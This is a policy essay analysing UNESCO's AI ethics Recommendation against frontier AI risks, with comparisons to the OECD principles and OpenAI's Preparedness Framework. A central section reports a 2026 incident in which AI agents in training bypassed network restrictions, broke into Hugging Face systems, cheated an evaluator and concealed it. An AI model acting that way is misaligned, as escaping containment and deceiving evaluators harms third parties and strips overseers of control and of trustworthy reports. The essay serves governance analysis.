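UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI took place in Riyadh in September 2026, with about 1,200 participants. Xinhua reported that, at the opening, Alghamdi called for policies that states can implement, effective tools for managing risk, and institutions able to apply them. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, noted growing concern about the safety of AI and the oversight of its expanding capabilities.

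On 15 September, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics announced a joint declaration after a closed ministerial session. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a report from Senegal's press agency, the participants stressed the importance of continuing to build on the Recommendation, which they described as a common framework for ethical, safe, inclusive and sustainable AI. The declaration also calls for closer cooperation between governments, companies, universities and civil society, and for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa.

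About sixty ministers and international representatives attended the forum, but allAfrica attributes the declaration to the three hosts and lists no states that signed it. It also mentions no deadline, budget, safety test or new reporting duty. On this evidence, the declaration reaffirms a voluntary text without adding any obligation. Its most specific request is that UNESCO give member states more support in writing national AI strategies.

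## What the principle offers to the frontier AI debate, 2023 to 2026

UNESCO's member states adopted paragraph 27 a year before ChatGPT made frontier AI a public issue. The debate that followed has three main concerns. The first is dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The second is misaligned goals, which arise when training leads a model to pursue something its developers did not want, such as a high test score by any means available. The third is loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, defines this as people having no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts to advise governments on the science of AI.

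The concerns are connected because the damage a misaligned goal can do grows with the model's ability to act on it, for example by writing attack software and avoiding detection.

### UNESCO's statements on frontier models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology workers signed it, including Elon Musk. CGTN (2023) reported that UNESCO responded on 30 March by calling on governments to implement the Recommendation "fully and immediately". According to Fox News, UNESCO said the Recommendation provides "all necessary safeguards", and its Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, said it was "high time" to implement the strategies and regulations nationally.

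UNESCO thus saw the problem as a failure to apply existing rules. But the signatories wanted a halt at a particular level of capability, and the Recommendation doesn't specify one. A government could have cited the Recommendation in support of a pause, since paragraph 1 describes it as a basis on which societies can "accept or reject AI technologies". But the phrase "all necessary safeguards" was an overstatement, because the Recommendation gives no guidance on when to begin a pause, how to enforce it or what would justify ending it.

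UNESCO examined the new systems more closely that June in a policy paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), UNESCO's notice announcing the paper, describes a procedural framework for reducing risks throughout a project's life cycle. The Decoder's *UNESCO publishes policy paper on AI foundation models* quotes two steps the paper suggested to OpenAI: disclosing all of GPT-4's training data and making sure that ChatGPT gives references for its factual claims. These steps would make the products easier to check. The training data might also offer some clues about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, but neither step would show whether it could.

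In February 2024 eight companies signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation. According to UNESCO's press release *AI Ethics*, the agreement commits them to due diligence to meet safety standards, treats testing before release as essential, and provides for further risk assessment afterwards. Microsoft signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. UNESCO used strong wording for a letter of commitment when it wrote that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part in guaranteeing human rights.

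Present-day social harms have remained prominent in UNESCO's work. *From code to cooperation* (2025), a Mail & Guardian article on how UNESCO and the G20 can shape ethical AI, warns of tools that deepen inequality, automate discrimination and erode democratic values. At the Riyadh forum in September 2026, UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, acknowledged that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Her assessment was more cautious than UNESCO's 2023 claim.

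### The Hugging Face breach

Six days after Regnér spoke, the UN panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerns a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intruders were AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating these agents on cybersecurity tasks. They bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which reprints a UN News report.

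Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody chose, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

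The first half of paragraph 27 fits the case well, except that it concerns "human, environmental and ecosystem" safety, which does not obviously include damage to a company's servers. Paragraph 14 helps here, since it covers economic harm to people and communities. Hugging Face did not want the intrusion, so it was an "unwanted harm" whatever OpenAI intended. Because "unwanted" depends on the victim's wishes, there is no need to settle whether AI agents can intend anything.

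The security half fits less well. "Vulnerabilities to attack" most naturally means weaknesses through which someone could attack an AI system, as with the forged readings in the hospital's triage program, but here the AI systems were the attackers. The paragraph does not specify whose vulnerabilities it means, so a broader reading is possible. The evaluator that the agents cheated was part of their development, and arguably so was the network that was supposed to contain them. On this reading, OpenAI should have removed the weaknesses in both. The clause would still be hard to apply to weaknesses in the computers of an unconnected business, such as a bank, even though such a business could be the next victim.

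### What paragraphs 27 and 64 would have required

Most of the duty would have fallen on OpenAI, which built the agents, set their tasks and ran the tests. Paragraph 27 applies "throughout the life cycle", which UNESCO defines to include research, development and validation, so it covers agents that were not yet on the market. Paragraph 51 recommends testing risky systems before release, but here the testing itself led to the harm, so the risk assessment that paragraph 25 requires should have come before the tests. Under paragraph 52, businesses should also monitor every phase of the life cycle.

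OpenAI should have isolated the test machines, checked that the isolation worked, monitored the agents and kept a reliable way to stop them. The Recommendation lists none of these precautions, so they are an inference from its general duties. They are also fairly ordinary, which fits the panel's finding about basic cybersecurity.

Hugging Face also had a duty, because a company that distributes models is an AI actor, and under paragraph 27 it should remove the weaknesses in its own platform. The principle does not specify how much responsibility a victim whose defences failed should bear.

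The standards that governments and international organisations should develop under paragraph 64 could also have covered this kind of testing. One such standard might require an independent laboratory to run an agent a thousand times in a closed environment and count how often it escapes. A developer could then run its most capable agents only in environments with the highest grade. Governments could have started on such a standard before the breach, since states adopted paragraph 64 in 2021.

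But the paragraph assumes that assessors can measure a system "objectively", and the breach casts doubt on this. Unlike a car's brakes, an agent can cheat its evaluator, conceal the fact, and earn a grade it does not deserve. The panel also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, so an escape rate measured on one generation of agents may be a poor guide to the next.

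Paragraph 64 also calls on states and businesses to support research into safety and security risks. Bengio said that the case "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained", and research on those questions would qualify. The May 2020 draft covered such research more directly because it called for research on different approaches to long-term AI. The drafters later cut those words.

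### Comparison with the OECD and OpenAI

The OECD updated its own Recommendation on AI in May 2024, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. Besides ruling out "unreasonable" risks, its principle 1.4 directly addresses loss of control by calling for mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". UNESCO's closest equivalent is paragraph 36, under which the decision to cede control to an AI system always remains with humans. That paragraph establishes who should be in charge, but does not ensure that they can shut the system down.

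Company frameworks are narrower and more detailed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

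| | Paragraph 27 | OECD principle 1.4 | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | All AI | OpenAI's most capable models |
| Harms covered | Any unwanted harm | Unreasonable safety or security risks | Severe harm from the listed abilities |
| When safeguards are due | Whole life cycle | Whole life cycle | Before deployment at High; also during development at Critical |
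| What they must achieve | Avoid, address, prevent and eliminate harm | Keep risk reasonable; allow people to override the system | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who judges the result | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI's leadership |

OpenAI's engineers can act on their framework, unlike paragraph 27, because it specifies which abilities to look for and what to do if they find them. But the Hugging Face breach caused far less than what the company defines as severe harm, and it happened during training and evaluation, when the framework requires the least for models below the Critical threshold. UNESCO's principle covers both small harms and the early stages of development.

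The documents also differ on how much risk may remain. The OECD accepts reasonable risk, and OpenAI accepts whatever is left once it has sufficiently minimised the danger. Read literally, "eliminated" in paragraph 27 would mean that no risk may remain. That would stop frontier development, because testers can never prove that they have found every dangerous ability. Some supporters of a pause might welcome this, but 193 governments are unlikely to have agreed to it through one word. If paragraph 27 instead means that developers should remove the risks they can and justify the rest, it is closer to the other two documents.

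Under OpenAI's framework, the company that profits from a model also decides how much risk the public should bear. Paragraph 27 does not name a better judge, but its stricter wording puts the burden on the developer to explain why any harm remains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted a similar burden at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), which reported the remark, does not mention who would assess that evidence.

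### Three views of the principle

In 2023, UNESCO held that a broad framework based on human rights already covers the most capable models. The Recommendation's text gives good grounds for this position. The right to life covers a person killed in an attack with an AI-designed pathogen as well as a patient who dies after a triage error. The Recommendation's aims include the interests of future generations (paragraph 8), and paragraph 54 calls for governance that anticipates problems and can redress harm across borders. The panel found that AI failures can cross both company and national boundaries.

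Human rights bodies have also treated frontier AI as part of their work. The National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) draws lessons for human rights from the panel's brief. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk". A week later he wrote to governments and frontier companies about "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Türk also called for new global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. He evidently thinks that extreme risks are a human rights matter that existing texts do not adequately address.

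Others hold that general principles give frontier developers too little guidance. UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the panel's findings of July 2026, counts more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and describes them as fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. It adds that the companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. At the Security Council, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating frontier models. None of these criticisms mentions UNESCO, but they apply to paragraph 27, which does not specify what a developer should test for or which result should stop a training run.

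UNESCO could fairly reply that a principle is not supposed to provide this detail, which paragraph 64 leaves to later standards. On that view, the slow work on those standards is more to blame than the 2021 wording. But the standard that would help a developer decide whether to continue a training run has still not been written.

Another objection is that extreme risks draw attention away from present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, though it accepts that developers of highly capable systems must eventually address the extreme ones. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a related complaint about the Hugging Face brief. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built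 them to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its norms weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They contend that by calling this misalignment, the panel shifted the blame from the company to the model and proposed technical remedies where liability law would be enough.

They are right that responsibility should stay with the company. Under paragraph 68 of the Recommendation, states should introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary and should not give AI systems legal personality. The panel's finding about overlooked cybersecurity also supports their view. But their account of the cause is compatible with the panel's. A system that takes harmful shortcuts to a fixed goal is what many researchers would call misaligned, and the developer can be liable for building it. Liability also takes effect mainly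 after harm has occurred. The brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote, notes that some losses may be "too large for a single firm to cover", and in those cases a court award would not fully compensate the victims.

Efforts to prevent present harms and future harms compete with each other when money and diplomatic time are limited. They conflict less in the Hugging Face case, where secure test environments, monitoring and clear liability would have protected a company in 2026 and would also reduce the danger from more capable agents later. Paragraph 27 does not distinguish between the two aims, which is an advantage here but does not help governments divide a research budget.

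### Where authority now lies

The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It had left at the end of December 2018 and did not return until July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. It was a member during the Hugging Face breach, but will leave less than six months after the breach ended.

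The US withdrawal from UNESCO matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Under paragraph 42, member states should protect human rights with respect to the AI actors within their territory and control, and the US government has the most direct legal power over these three. After leaving, it will no longer have to report to UNESCO on the Recommendation or be able to vote on revisions. The immediate loss is modest, since the Recommendation is voluntary and US membership did not produce the standards that paragraph 64 calls for. American companies can still make commitments to UNESCO, as Microsoft did. But UNESCO will have less influence with the government whose cooperation matters most for a frontier AI standard.

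The United States remains a member of the UN itself, where much of the discussion of frontier AI takes place. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council on 24 November that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight. He also said the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

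Guterres said states should cooperate through the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that is open to every country and will meet in New York in May 2027. Neither Xinhua's report of the speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), nor the panel's press release on the Hugging Face brief mentions UNESCO's Recommendation. Some UNESCO staff work in the panel's secretariat, but the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work.

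Neither Guterres nor the panel can impose rules. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the panel's mandate as policy-relevant but "not policy-prescriptive", so the September brief reviews options without recommending any. The decision rests with governments, especially those that host the leading developers. If they agree on common baselines and ways to test frontier models, they will be doing much of what paragraph 64 has recommended since 2021.
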